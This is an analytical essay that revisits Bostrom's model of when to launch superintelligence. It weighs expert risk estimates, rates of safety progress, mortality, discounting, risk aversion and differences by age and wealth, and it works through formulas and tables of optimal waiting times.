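If AI safety progresses by 10% a year, the death rate Bostrom assumes implies that people who put the risk from AI at 10% should launch superintelligence immediately, but the real death rate implies they should wait.

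### Where current estimates of the risk fall

In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper also reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. Those people had chosen to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts in general think.

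Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, points out that the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with most answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Company leaders give similar or higher figures. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the estimates by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at about 10–25%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave much lower figures. In March 2026, they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that.

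The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the most recent expert panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 10% if progress was fast and AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median was 2% if progress was slow and AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030.

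According to Bostrom's table, people who take p0 to be 5% or 10% should launch at once unless safety progress is very fast. Expected life years fall linearly as p0 rises, so someone who thinks each surveyed researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean of their estimates, 16%, rather than the median, 5%. With the real death rate, a 16% risk justifies some waiting if safety progress is faster than about 4% a year, while a 5% risk justifies it only if progress is faster than 13% a year.

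None of these surveys measures p0 exactly. Some count outcomes in which people lose power but stay alive, and what the panel counted as a catastrophe could leave nearly 90% of people alive, so the figures are too high for a model of deaths. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes the same ambiguity in "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for these estimates, which some people use for literal extinction and others use more broadly.

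But p0 is also the risk of launching today, while survey respondents estimate the risk in the future they expect, in which developers do at least some more safety work first. Someone who expects that work to halve the danger and answers 10% should enter 20% in the model. This difference could easily outweigh the other errors. The panel also spread the danger over a long period. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put only a 1% chance on a catastrophe by 2030 and 5% by 2050, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which all the risk comes on a single day.

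The most extreme risk estimates show how much the wait can depend on the rate of safety progress. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers it effectively zero. The survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, which may explain some of the disagreement. LeCun's estimate implies launching immediately at any rate of progress. Yampolskiy's implies waiting about 16 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, 58 years if it cuts the risk by 0.1% a year, and forever if it doesn't reduce the risk at all.

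People who think the danger is low needn't favour haste, either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Even if they cared only about the life expectancy of people alive today, they could consistently hold that view while putting the risk at 5% or 10%, provided they thought a few more years of safety work would reduce it substantially.

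### How fast does safety work reduce the risk?

The rate of safety progress is the least known number in the model. Governments measure death rates every year, and researchers can at least say how dangerous they think AI is. But nobody has launched a superintelligence, so there is no record of failures to show whether the danger is falling by 1% a year or by 50%. Bostrom shows results for rates from 0% to 99% rather than estimating one.

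Repeating the same survey each year wouldn't settle how long to wait. If researchers find and fix a dangerous flaw that everyone had missed, a launch becomes safer, but people's estimates of the risk may go up because they now realise how much they had overlooked. Estimates also change as AI becomes more capable. The system that developers could launch in five years would be more powerful than today's. If its power grew faster than their ability to control it, waiting would make the launch more dangerous, and the only sensible options would be to launch today or never.

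The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers some indirect evidence of how quickly waiting reduces the risk. Its optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because society and policymakers have less time to adapt. The median expert's risk estimate for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. If slow progress delays superintelligence by 20 years, and the whole difference comes from safety work and adaptation during those years, the risk falls by about 8% a year. With a ten-year delay, it would fall by about 15% a year. These rates are probably too high, because in some of the slow scenarios AI may never become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe this century. The experts also weren't asked for a rate. Still, 8% to 15% is close to the range in which the choice between launching and waiting depends on the details.

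Progress is also unlikely to be steady. Suppose the risk is 50% and people plan to wait 9.4 years because they expect to cut it by 10% a year, but safety research stalls for good after three years, with the risk at 36%. The best response is to launch immediately, despite the danger, because further waiting would not reduce the risk. If they kept to the original date, almost 15% of the people then alive would die before the launch, at the mortality rate Bostrom assumes. If progress instead sped up, people who launched on the original date might miss a large improvement that was only a year away.

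Safety work might also be unable to bring the risk below some level. If that level is 10%, the risk starts at 50%, and only the part above 10% shrinks, by 10% a year, people alive today should launch after 8.3 years. The risk would then be about 27%. They would accept more risk than in the basic model because further waiting would remove less of it.

Breakthroughs can justify much longer waits than steady progress can. Suppose the risk stays at 50% until somebody makes a discovery that cuts it to 5%, with a 5% chance of this each year. Launching now is worth 700 years. Waiting for the discovery, however long it takes, is worth 900, even though the average wait is 20 years and a third of the people alive today would die first. Waiting is better as long as the yearly chance of a discovery is above about 2.6%. The best policy in this case is to wait for the discovery rather than for a set date.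 But if 30 years went by without one, people would have good reason to think the chance was lower than they had assumed, and eventually they should give up and launch.

Nobody knows how quickly safety work reduces the risk, so it may be worth waiting simply to find out. Suppose the risk is 20%, safety work will either halve it every year or achieve nothing, and one year of research would show which. Launching now is worth 1,120 years. If people wait a year and learn that research achieves nothing, they launch then and end up with about 1,093 years. If they learn that it halves the risk, they keep waiting until the best moment and end up with about 1,271. The first year's wait is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 15% chance that research halves the risk. With the real death rate of 0.8%, a chance of less than 4% would be enough. One year of research would probably give a less clear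 answer than this, which would make the wait less valuable.

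## How do impatience, better lives and risk aversion change the answer?

The basic model values every year of life equally, regardless of when it comes, how good it is, or how many years the person has already lived. Bostrom drops these assumptions one at a time. The table below shows the results for two cases from the basic model, in which the risk today is 20% or 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year.

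| What the model includes | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Also 3% discounting | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also life twice as good after launch | 24.7% | none | 6.7 years |
| Also risk aversion of 0.26 | 17.9% or 20.6% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

### Impatience

The pure time discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value only because it comes later. The mortality hazards separately account for the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. At a rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this one, and a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much.

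Discounting reduces the value of a very long life far more than that of an ordinary one. With a constant mortality hazard m and a discount rate ρ, the expected value of a life is 1/(m + ρ) instead of 1/m. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years that people can expect without a launch are worth 18.2 discounted years, and the 1,400 years they can expect after a successful launch are worth only 32.6. Even living forever would be worth only 33.3. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as no launch, instead of 35 times as much, so if the only options are launching today and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

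The effect on timing is smaller. In the basic model, people launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6%, and the ordinary life they live during a year of waiting hardly affects when they launch.

With 3% discounting, waiting another year at that level of risk reduces the value of a successful launch by 5.5%, 2.5% because people die and 3% because the benefits come a year later. That is a loss of about 1.46 discounted years per person. The lower risk adds only 0.64 years, but the extra year of ordinary life still counts as one, so the total gain is 1.64. That ordinary year is now most of the reason to wait, and people should wait until the risk falls to 15.1%.

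The exact discount rate makes little difference in these two cases. At 1.5%, the waits are 1.7 and 10.4 years, and at 5% they are 3.8 and 12.5. The rate matters much more when safety work is slow. With a 50% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once, while with 3% discounting it is to wait 142 years. At the model's constant death rate, only about 3% of people alive today would live to see that launch, and in reality almost none would, so for the people the model covers, waiting that long amounts to never launching.

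Discounting at 3% also means strongly preferring earlier years of one's own life to later ones. A 20-year-old who discounts at this rate counts a year at age 60 as worth 30% of a year now. At 59, the same person will probably think that valuation was too low.

### Better lives

Let k be the quality of life after a successful launch divided by its quality now (q1/q0 in the earlier notation). If k is 2, a person who counts years equally would give up two years at today's quality for one year after a successful launch.

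The value of a successful launch to someone alive at the time, measured in ordinary discounted years, is then C = k/(m1 + ρ). Waiting a little longer brings ordinary life at a rate of one year per year and saves r · p · C through lower risk. It costs (m0 + ρ) · (1 − p) · C through deaths and delay. Setting the gains equal to the cost and solving for p gives the combined threshold:

p* = (m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/k) / (m0 + ρ + r)

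With k = 1 and ρ = 0, this is the basic threshold. With k = 2 and ρ = 3%, it is 0.0396/0.1604, or 24.7%. People who start at a 20% risk are already below that and launch immediately, while those who start at 50% wait 6.7 years. But the model assumes a 2.5% death rate, and the real rate is about 0.8%. With the real rate, the formula gives a wait of 2.2 years from a 20% risk and 10.9 years from 50%, so the case for launching immediately at 20% depends on the model's exaggerated death rate.

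Without discounting, better lives barely change the answer. A successful launch is already worth 1,400 years, and doubling that shortens the waits only from 8.1 months to 6.4 and from 9.4 years to 9.2. Discounting cuts the 1,400 years to 32.6, so it matters a lot whether those years are better than the ones people live while they wait.

There is a limit to how much haste a better future can justify. As k grows without end, the term (m1 + ρ)/k vanishes and the threshold approaches

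(m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + r)

which is 34.3% at 3% discounting and 10% progress. With lives ten times as good as today's, the threshold is already 32.4%. Even if success were infinitely good, people who faced a 50% risk should still wait 3.6 years. A future that good makes everything else negligible, so all that matters is the chance of reaching it, and at a 50% risk a year of safety work raises that chance by more than a year of deaths and delay takes away. The argument that paradise is worth any gamble works only if people must launch now or never.

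### When impatience favours haste

Discounting pulls in two directions once life after the launch is better. It shrinks the distant centuries relative to the ordinary years lived while waiting, which favours a later launch. It also makes people unwilling to put off a better life, which favours an earlier one. Bostrom notes that the second effect wins when the difference in quality is large enough. The threshold formula shows how large: p* rises with ρ only if

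k > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

The required k depends heavily on how fast safety improves. For lives twice as good, Bostrom's appendix gives optimal waits at three discount rates, and these waits fit the condition.

| Yearly cut in risk | k must exceed | Risk today | Wait at 1.5% | Wait at 3% | Wait at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.04 | 50% | 3.5 years | 3.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 10% | 1.23 | 50% | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
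| 1% | 3.4 | 80% | 21.9 years | 27.1 years | 31.4 years |
| 0.1% | 25.3 | 95% | 192 years | 294 years | 374 years |

More impatient people launch earlier in the first two rows, where k = 2 is above the required level, and later in the last two, where it is below. When safety work is slow, people launch while the danger is still high, so they risk the ordinary life they have now for a long life they may well not get. An impatient person needs a much better future to accept that risk.

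### Risk aversion

Bostrom doubts that most people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, although their expected years would be the same either way. One explanation is that extra years lose value as life gets longer. The model represents this with a utility function that economists often apply to money:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is the total of discounted QALYs from today onwards, and γ sets how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is zero, every year counts the same. Bostrom's main value for γ is 0.26, so utility is proportional to x^0.74.

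This curve is gentle. Doubling a life makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so a person with 40 years left would reject the coin flip but accept one that offered at least 102 years. A year added to a life of 1,390 years is still worth 37% as much as one added to a life of 30 years. Without discounting, 1,400 years are worth 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times, and the launch-now-or-never limit falls only from 97% to 93%.

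With discounting and doubled quality of life also included, risk aversion lengthens the wait from zero to 1.1 years in the 20% case and from 6.7 to 8.4 years in the 50% case. The waits are 1.8 months and 7.7 years with a γ of 0.15, and 1.9 years and 9.0 years with a γ of 0.35.

The risk at launch is 17.9% in the first case and 20.6% in the second, so there is no longer a single threshold. The curve starts from zero today, which makes the first few years the most valuable. People who have waited eight years have already had those years, so they have less to lose by gambling with the rest. Starting the curve at zero also produces some odd entries in Bostrom's tables, such as a recommended wait of 3.1 days.

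The speed of safety work affects the risk at launch much more than preferences do. With the same preferences and a 50% risk today, people launch when the risk has fallen to 47.9% if safety work cuts it by 1% a year, to 4.2% if safety work cuts it by 50% a year, and to 1.3% if safety work cuts it by 90% a year.

The model also treats risk aversion inconsistently. It applies the curve to the average life that a launch date would give, rather than to each person's life before averaging. Risk aversion therefore affects how people weigh a failed launch but not how they weigh dying of a heart attack a month before a successful one, though the two are equally bad for the person who dies. Applying the same curve to each life gives waits of about four months and 7.6 years, which removes roughly half of the extra delay in the 50% case and more in the 20% case.

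### Where 0.26 comes from

The figure matches the result of an experiment by Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility* (2005). They wanted to measure how much people value extra years separately from how they handle probabilities. In an earlier study of men with testicular cancer, the median patient was indifferent between four years of good health for certain and a gamble with equal chances of ten years and immediate death. That answer fits a curve much like Bostrom's, but it also fits someone who values every year equally and treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%.

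Bleichrodt and Pinto asked 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine that they had either disease A or disease B, with equal probability, and had to choose a treatment before finding out which. The first treatment gave 55 years of life with A and none with B. The second gave 45 years with A and some years with B. The students were asked how many years with B would make up for the ten lost with A, and their median answer was 2.3. The researchers then improved the first treatment so that it also gave 2.3 years with B, and asked again. The median rose to 5.1 years, and after four more rounds it reached 22.6.

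Each step makes up for the same loss, so each step is worth the same to the student. But the first step was 2.3 years and the last was 5.3, so later years were worth less. The chance of each disease is the same under both treatments, so it doesn't matter how a student perceives a 50% chance. Power curves fitted to the students' answers had an average exponent of 0.74, and one minus that is 0.26. A second experiment with 32 students, who imagined living with back pain or migraine, gave average exponents of 0.81 and 0.75.

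Bostrom's high value, 0.35, matches the result of a larger Spanish study by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*. They asked 977 people how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in various states of illness, then used the answers to predict how another 300 people would value lives that mixed illness and health. A power curve with an exponent of 0.65 (1 minus 0.35) predicted best, clearly outperforming both a straight line and an exponential curve.

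Both papers warn that the curve may reflect more than the declining value of extra years. Bleichrodt and Pinto's students may have valued later years less because they came later, and Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues note that the exponent may combine attitudes to risk, impatience and declining value. Bostrom also applies 3% discounting, so the model may count the same impatience twice. Removing the risk aversion brings the waits back to zero and 6.7 years. Removing the discounting instead lengthens them to about 3 and 11.5 years, so it isn't clear whether the double counting makes the waits too long or too short.

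### From 25 years to 1,400

The students compared lives of at most 55 years, and the researchers measured the curve only up to around 25. The model extends it over centuries, where other curves that fit the same answers behave very differently.

Bleichrodt and Pinto also fitted an exponential curve, which discounts each later year at a constant rate, here about 4.6% a year. They found no significant difference in fit between this curve and the power curve. The two are nearly the same over the first 25 years, but a life of 1,400 years is worth 14 times as much as one of 40 years on the power curve and only 1.2 times as much on the exponential curve. The launch-now-or-never limit is 93% with the power curve and 16% with the exponential curve.

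The Spanish study supports the power curve, but it too covers short periods. A power curve also implies that people would give up the same share of their remaining life for better health however long that life is. Someone who would trade one year out of ten for a cure would have to trade 140 out of 1,400. *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) describes the evidence for this as mixed even over ordinary lifespans.

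The choice of curve matters less for timing. Discounting at 4.6%, with no further risk aversion, gives waits of 3.5 and 12.2 years if life after the launch is no better than now, and zero and 5.9 years if it is twice as good. Bostrom also tries a much flatter exponential curve with 3% discounting and doubled quality of life, which gives waits of zero and 7.4 years.

So these studies cannot show whether launching immediately at a 50% risk would be better than never launching. They cast less doubt on the conclusion that people facing a 50% risk should wait several years, because that conclusion depends mainly on how quickly safety work reduces the risk and how many people die in the meantime.

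### People who don't want extra centuries

Some people may place no value on living for centuries. The threshold formula can represent them if 1/m1 stands for the number of years a person would value after a launch, rather than the number medicine could provide. The table below uses this interpretation and assumes 10% progress a year, no discounting and no improvement in quality of life.

| Years of life after launch that the person values | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
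|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no gain) | 0% | never launch | never launch |
| 60 | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 100 | 11.5% | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 200 | 15.3% | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |

Someone who wants only the 40 years they already expect gains nothing from a longer life, so no risk of death is worth taking for one. But wanting 200 years instead of 1,400 lengthens either wait by less than two years, so the answer stays close to Bostrom's.

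Better lives could also persuade someone who gives extra years no value to launch. If life after a launch were twice as good, they would launch once the risk fell to 9.6%, which would take seven years from a starting risk of 20% and nearly 16 from 50%. If it were ten times as good, the threshold would be 17.3%, almost as high as for someone who wants 1,400 years.

Ordinary life makes it hard to tell how many people feel this way. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, who might be expected to care least about living longer. Researchers asked how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. The people who would have made medical decisions for them underestimated this reluctance, and patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to trade time away.

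The study is good evidence against assuming that old and ill people have had enough of life, and it counts against the view that seventy years is a full life. But it concerns only a single year, and a patient who badly wants to live another year may still not want to live for centuries.

### Why longer life justifies more risk than wealth does

Superintelligence might make people rich as well as long-lived. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares how much risk each benefit would justify. In one model, a planner can adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The planner also counts people born later, so the results don't strictly describe the interests of people alive today.

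Jones also uses the symbol γ, but for how quickly extra consumption, rather than extra years, loses value. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

| How quickly consumption loses value (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and yearly mortality falls from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, halving mortality multiplies the acceptable risk by six. The reason is that money soon runs out of ways to make a year better. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If average consumption today is set to 1, this estimate and γ = 2 imply that a year with consumption c is worth

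u(c) = 7 − 1/c

A year is worth 6 at today's consumption and can never be worth more than 7, however rich a person becomes. Infinite wealth would make each year only a sixth better, while a person who dies in a catastrophe loses all 6. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the planner would accept a risk of only 7.1%, partly because ordinary growth would eventually bring people much of the same gain.

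Longer life has no such ceiling in this model. A catastrophe takes away years of life and a medical breakthrough adds them, so the two are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". If nobody discounted the future, doubling life expectancy would just offset a 50% risk of death, as in a coin flip for double or nothing. But this advantage depends on a second century of life being worth as much as the first. Jones's planner discounts later years but does not otherwise value them less as life gets longer. If they do lose value, as they do for Bostrom's risk-averse people, longer life justifies less risk too.

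Jones's estimate implies that wealth alone could make life after a launch at most about 1.17 times as good for an average American, which is less than the doubling Bostrom supposes. For someone who consumes a quarter as much, it could make life up to 2.3 times as good. Better health might not add much, if the hospital patients' answers are a guide. Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health values a healthy year at most 1.09 times as much as a year in their present condition.

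Multiplying the two limits for an average American gives a k of about 1.27. With 3% discounting and no risk aversion, the optimal wait would be about four months if the risk starts at 20% and nine years if it starts at 50%, close to the basic model's answers. Doubling the quality of life would take something beyond money and good health as we now understand it. A superintelligence might provide this, for example through new abilities or pleasures, but nobody has experienced these, so we can't yet ask people how many ordinary years they would trade for them.

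## Do the old and the young want different dates?

The models so far give one date for everyone, based on the average person's 40 remaining years. But a launch in 15 years would come too late for most people who are now 80, while nearly everyone who is now 20 would live to see it. People of different ages can therefore want different dates even if they agree about the danger and care only about their own survival.

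The basic formula gives a rough estimate of the gap if m0 describes one person instead of the whole world. If the risk today is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should wait about four months. Someone with 40 years left should wait 9.4 years, and someone with 60 years left, 12.7 years. A person with 10 years left has roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying each year, so from the start they lose about as much by waiting as they gain.

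According to *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), Americans have on average 59.7 years left at age 20, 41.0 at 40, 19.7 at 65 and 9.4 at 80. So the person with 10 years left is about 79, the one with 40 is about 41, and the one with 60 is about 20.

### What a constant hazard misses

If the risk of death were constant, someone with a life expectancy of 40 years would have a 22% chance of dying within ten years. In the American life table, fewer than 3% of 40-year-olds die before 50, so people that age can wait much longer than the formula implies.

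The only change needed to use real death rates is to replace m0 in the launch threshold with the death rate at whatever age the person has reached. The threshold then rises as the person gets older, while the risk from AI falls, and the best time to launch is when the two meet. The table shows the results for American death rates in 2024 and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Expected years left | Age | Wait with a constant hazard | Wait with real death rates | Risk at launch with real death rates |
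|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 | 4 months | 3.3 years | 35% |
| 20 | 65 | 4.3 years | 9.2 years | 19% |
| 40 | 41 | 9.4 years | 19 years | 7% |
| 60 | 20 | 12.7 years | 28.5 years | 2.5% |

Everyone should wait longer than under the basic formula, and the difference in waiting time between the oldest and youngest people in the table grows from 12 years to 25. If the risk starts at 50%, only people over about 87 should want an immediate launch. At 20%, that age falls to 75, and the 65-year-old should wait four years, the 41-year-old 14 and the 20-year-old 23.

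A commenter on Bostrom's forum post complained that the paper claims to take the standpoint of everyone alive but really takes that of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. The table partly supports this, because the 9.4 years that the basic model recommends for the average person is almost exactly what a 65-year-old American should want.

Each side would do much worse on the other's best date. If people launched superintelligence on the 79-year-old's best date, the 20-year-old could expect about 910 years of life instead of 1,330. If they waited until the 20-year-old's best date, the 79-year-old would have to reach 107 to benefit, so their life expectancy would be barely higher than if nobody ever launched it.

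Impatience narrows the gap between old and young. If people discount the future at 3% a year and life is twice as good after the launch, the best wait is 2.9 years at age 79, 7.3 at 65, 12.2 at 41 and 13.7 at 20. Young people are unlikely to die while waiting, but waiting still delays the better life they want soon.

These figures describe people's interests, which may differ from what they say they want. Bostrom notes that groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, and that some people want an early launch for profit or glory. A survey showing that young people were more enthusiastic about AI than old people would not show that an early launch was in young people's interest.

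### The sick and the poor

Serious illness can matter more than age. Suppose a patient's chance of dying stays the same from year to year, and safety work cuts the risk of a launch by 10% a year. A patient of any age with a life expectancy of one year should then prefer an immediate launch at any risk up to 90%. For a patient with a life expectancy of five years, the limit is 65%. A constant chance of dying is a more realistic assumption for such patients than for healthy people, since a dangerous disease can kill at any time.

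Patients might also die after a successful launch but before doctors could treat them. That risk makes an early launch more urgent for people whose health is declining. If treatment arrived five years after launch, the 79-year-old's best wait before launch would fall from 3.3 years to about 1.3.

Poor people have less to lose in a catastrophe, because their lives are worse now, and more to gain if superintelligence makes everyone rich. On Jones's estimates, wealth could make life at most about 1.17 times as good for the average American and 2.3 times as good for someone who consumes a quarter as much. If both have 40 years left and discount at 3%, the formula gives a wait of just under ten years for the American and just over six for the poorer person. Even for someone whose life is barely worth living now, the wait is 3.6 years. Without discounting, poverty by itself makes almost no difference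 to the wait.

Poor people also tend to die younger, but poor countries have younger populations. *All countries*, a set of 2026 estimates from France's demographic institute, INED, gives a life expectancy at birth of 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe. People aged 65 or over make up 3.8% of the population in Africa and 21.4% in Europe. People in poor countries might therefore have more years left on average, which would be a reason for them to want a later launch.

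Bostrom replies that having younger populations does not make up for poor countries' lower life expectancy. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is considerably smaller in the average remaining years of people now alive, but people in rich countries still have more. Even if poor countries catch up somewhat, he thinks their people can expect to die sooner.

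That answers the question if the hazard is constant, but not with real death rates. If a successful launch would give everyone the same long life, the best date for a population depends on the share of its members who die each year. INED puts that at 7.5 per 1,000 in Africa and 11.4 in Europe, where far more people are old. If those rates stayed the same, then starting from a 50% risk, Africans as a group should wait about 20 years and Europeans about 16. So on this measure the younger populations do reverse the result, unless impatience and the prospect of a better life bring the African date forward.

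Among people of the same age, disadvantaged groups do have reason to want superintelligence sooner. In the life tables by Arias and colleagues, about 25% of American Indian and Alaska Native men aged 40 die before 60, compared with 2.4% of Asian women in the United States. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, the men should wait about 13 years and the women nearly 26. This difference in waiting time is larger than the one between a 41-year-old and a 20-year-old in the general population.

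### Giving priority to the worse off

If people want different dates, anyone choosing one for everyone has to decide how much each person's interests count. The models weight everyone's years equally, but prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this view makes the best date earlier, because worse-off people lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds, and because the old and the sick can't wait for better odds.

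In a population split equally between 20-year-olds and 79-year-olds, with each person's years counting the same, the best wait is 6.7 years if the risk starts at 50%. This is much closer to the 3.3 years that are best for the old than to the 28.5 that are best for the young, because by then about one in twelve of the surviving old people dies each year. The best wait falls to 5.2 years if the old people's years count double, and rises to 9.4 if the young people's years do.

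So the effect of prioritarianism depends on who is worse off, and Bostrom considers several ways to judge this by length of life.

If having fewer years left makes someone worse off, old people's interests deserve extra weight and the launch should come sooner. A 79-year-old who will soon become ill and die is worse off than a healthy 20-year-old.

Bostrom rejects the view that people are worse off for having lived fewer years, which would give the young extra weight and favor a later launch. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. There is one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived fewer years. Both would otherwise die at the same age, and either would gain 20 years from the drug.

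The example makes total length of life look like a better measure, since it gives the two patients equal claims. Its implications for the launch are less clear. At current American death rates, a 20-year-old can expect to live to about 80 and an 80-year-old to about 89, because the 80-year-old has already survived the risk of dying younger. On those figures the young are worse off, and the launch should come later.

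Bostrom expects the opposite for most people in wealthy countries, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. He thinks that if life expectancy keeps rising at recent rates, people now around 80 may have shorter total lives than either the young or the very oldest. For the 20-year-old to match the 80-year-old, progress would have to add almost ten years over the next six decades, or about 1.6 years per decade. That is plausible, but it makes this version of the argument for haste depend on a medical forecast. In poor countries, newborns also have short expected lives because infant mortality is high, and Bostrom says it isn't obvious how the effects add up.

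Prioritarian weighting is separate from the declining value of extra years. A meal may do more good for a hungry person than for someone who has just eaten, which is a reason to give it to the hungry person. If both were equally hungry, a prioritarian would still favour the one who was worse off in other ways. Similarly, a planner might give extra years to someone with a short life because the years are worth more to them, because they are worse off, or for both reasons.

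### Is seventy years enough?

Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, superintelligence should be launched much later.

If only the years before 70 count, the same 20-year-old can expect to live about 47 of the remaining 50 without superintelligence, at American death rates. A successful launch would raise that only to about 49, because few people die before 70. If the choice were to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk would be about 4%, compared with 96% if every year counts. A risk that started at 50% and fell by 10% a year would take more than 20 years to reach 4%. If superintelligence also doubled the quality of life, the limit would rise to about 52%, so a person who counts only the years before 70 could still have reason to take large risks for a better life.

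On this view, the 79-year-old has already had a full life and so has little to gain or lose either way. The young have a great deal to lose, and because they might die before 70, a prioritarian who accepts the view would give their interests extra weight. Both effects favor a later launch.

Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with what usually comes with it: illness, pain, loneliness, lost independence and little to look forward to. Extra years under those conditions may not be worth much, but after a successful launch people would be healthy again, and their friends and families would live on too. He asks why years should stop being valuable in such a world just because someone was born 70 years earlier. He also cites the hospital patients over 80, who were reluctant to give up time even in their present condition.

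This is a strong reply to the claim that more years would do old people no good. It is less effective against "fair innings", a related view in medical ethics about fairness between people. On this view, someone who dies at 30 has missed out on a fair share of life, so patients who have not yet had a normal lifespan should come first when treatment is scarce. A healthy 79-year-old might benefit enormously from another century and still have a weaker claim than a 20-year-old who might die in a failed launch.

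Bostrom points out that the lifespan that counts as fair innings would presumably grow if people normally lived longer. If 500 years became normal, a 79-year-old would have had 16% of a fair share and a 20-year-old 4%. Both would have strong claims to more life, and age would matter much less. But that norm would exist only after a successful launch. People deciding beforehand would still have to choose between today's standard, which favours the young and a later date, and one that might never apply.

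### Children and parents

Few people care only about themselves. When a commenter objected that people want their children to have happy lives, Bostrom agreed that this favours a later launch, but replied that people also want their parents to have happy lives, which favours an earlier one. He thinks the two roughly cancel out. He is also unsure whether friendship favours an earlier or a later launch, since the very old have often outlived their friends and the very young have not yet made many.

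The two kinds of care may cancel out in the total, but they can change what each person wants by very different amounts. Caring about a relative is like giving their years some weight alongside one's own, so the figures for the mixed population illustrate the difference. If a 79-year-old and their 20-year-old grandchild each cared half as much about the other as about themselves, the grandparent should want to wait 5.2 years instead of 3.3, and the grandchild 9.4 years instead of 28.5. If each cared about the other as much as about themselves, both should want to wait 6.7 years.

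The young person's date moves much further because a few years' delay can remove most of the grandparent's chance of living to see superintelligence, while it lowers the young person's own risk only gradually. But many people no longer have living grandparents, and having a 50-year-old parent is a much weaker reason to want an early date.

Prioritarian weighting complicates this, because giving more weight to the old also gives more weight to the people they love, who are mostly younger. Bostrom concludes that this slightly pushes back the best date.

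### When the people who count change

All these dates assume that people choose once and keep to their choice. But if the choice counts only people alive when it is made, it will count a different group in ten years. According to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, about 132.5 million people will be born in 2026. At that rate, about 1.3 billion people whom today's calculation leaves out will be born during a ten-year delay, and they would make up roughly one in seven of the people alive at the launch.

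With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the chance of catastrophe after ten years is 17%. The launch would then kill about 230 million of these children in expectation. Today's calculation includes neither those deaths nor the very long lives the children would have if the launch succeeded. When the date arrives, these children will exist, and anyone who counts existing people will have to include them.

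Repeating the calculation every year doesn't postpone the launch forever, because the risk keeps falling towards the threshold. But the date can move later as the people alive today get older and the calculation includes newborns. Suppose the death rate is 0.8% now and rises to 1.1% among today's people over the next 16 years. They should want to launch at that point, at a risk of about 9%. But if births keep the death rate of the whole population at 0.8%, the people alive then should wait about three more years, until the risk falls to 6.4%.

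The world's population is also ageing, which would reduce this difference. The United Nations (2024) projects that people aged 80 or over will outnumber infants by the mid-2030s. A higher death rate raises the threshold and makes an earlier launch better for people alive at the time.

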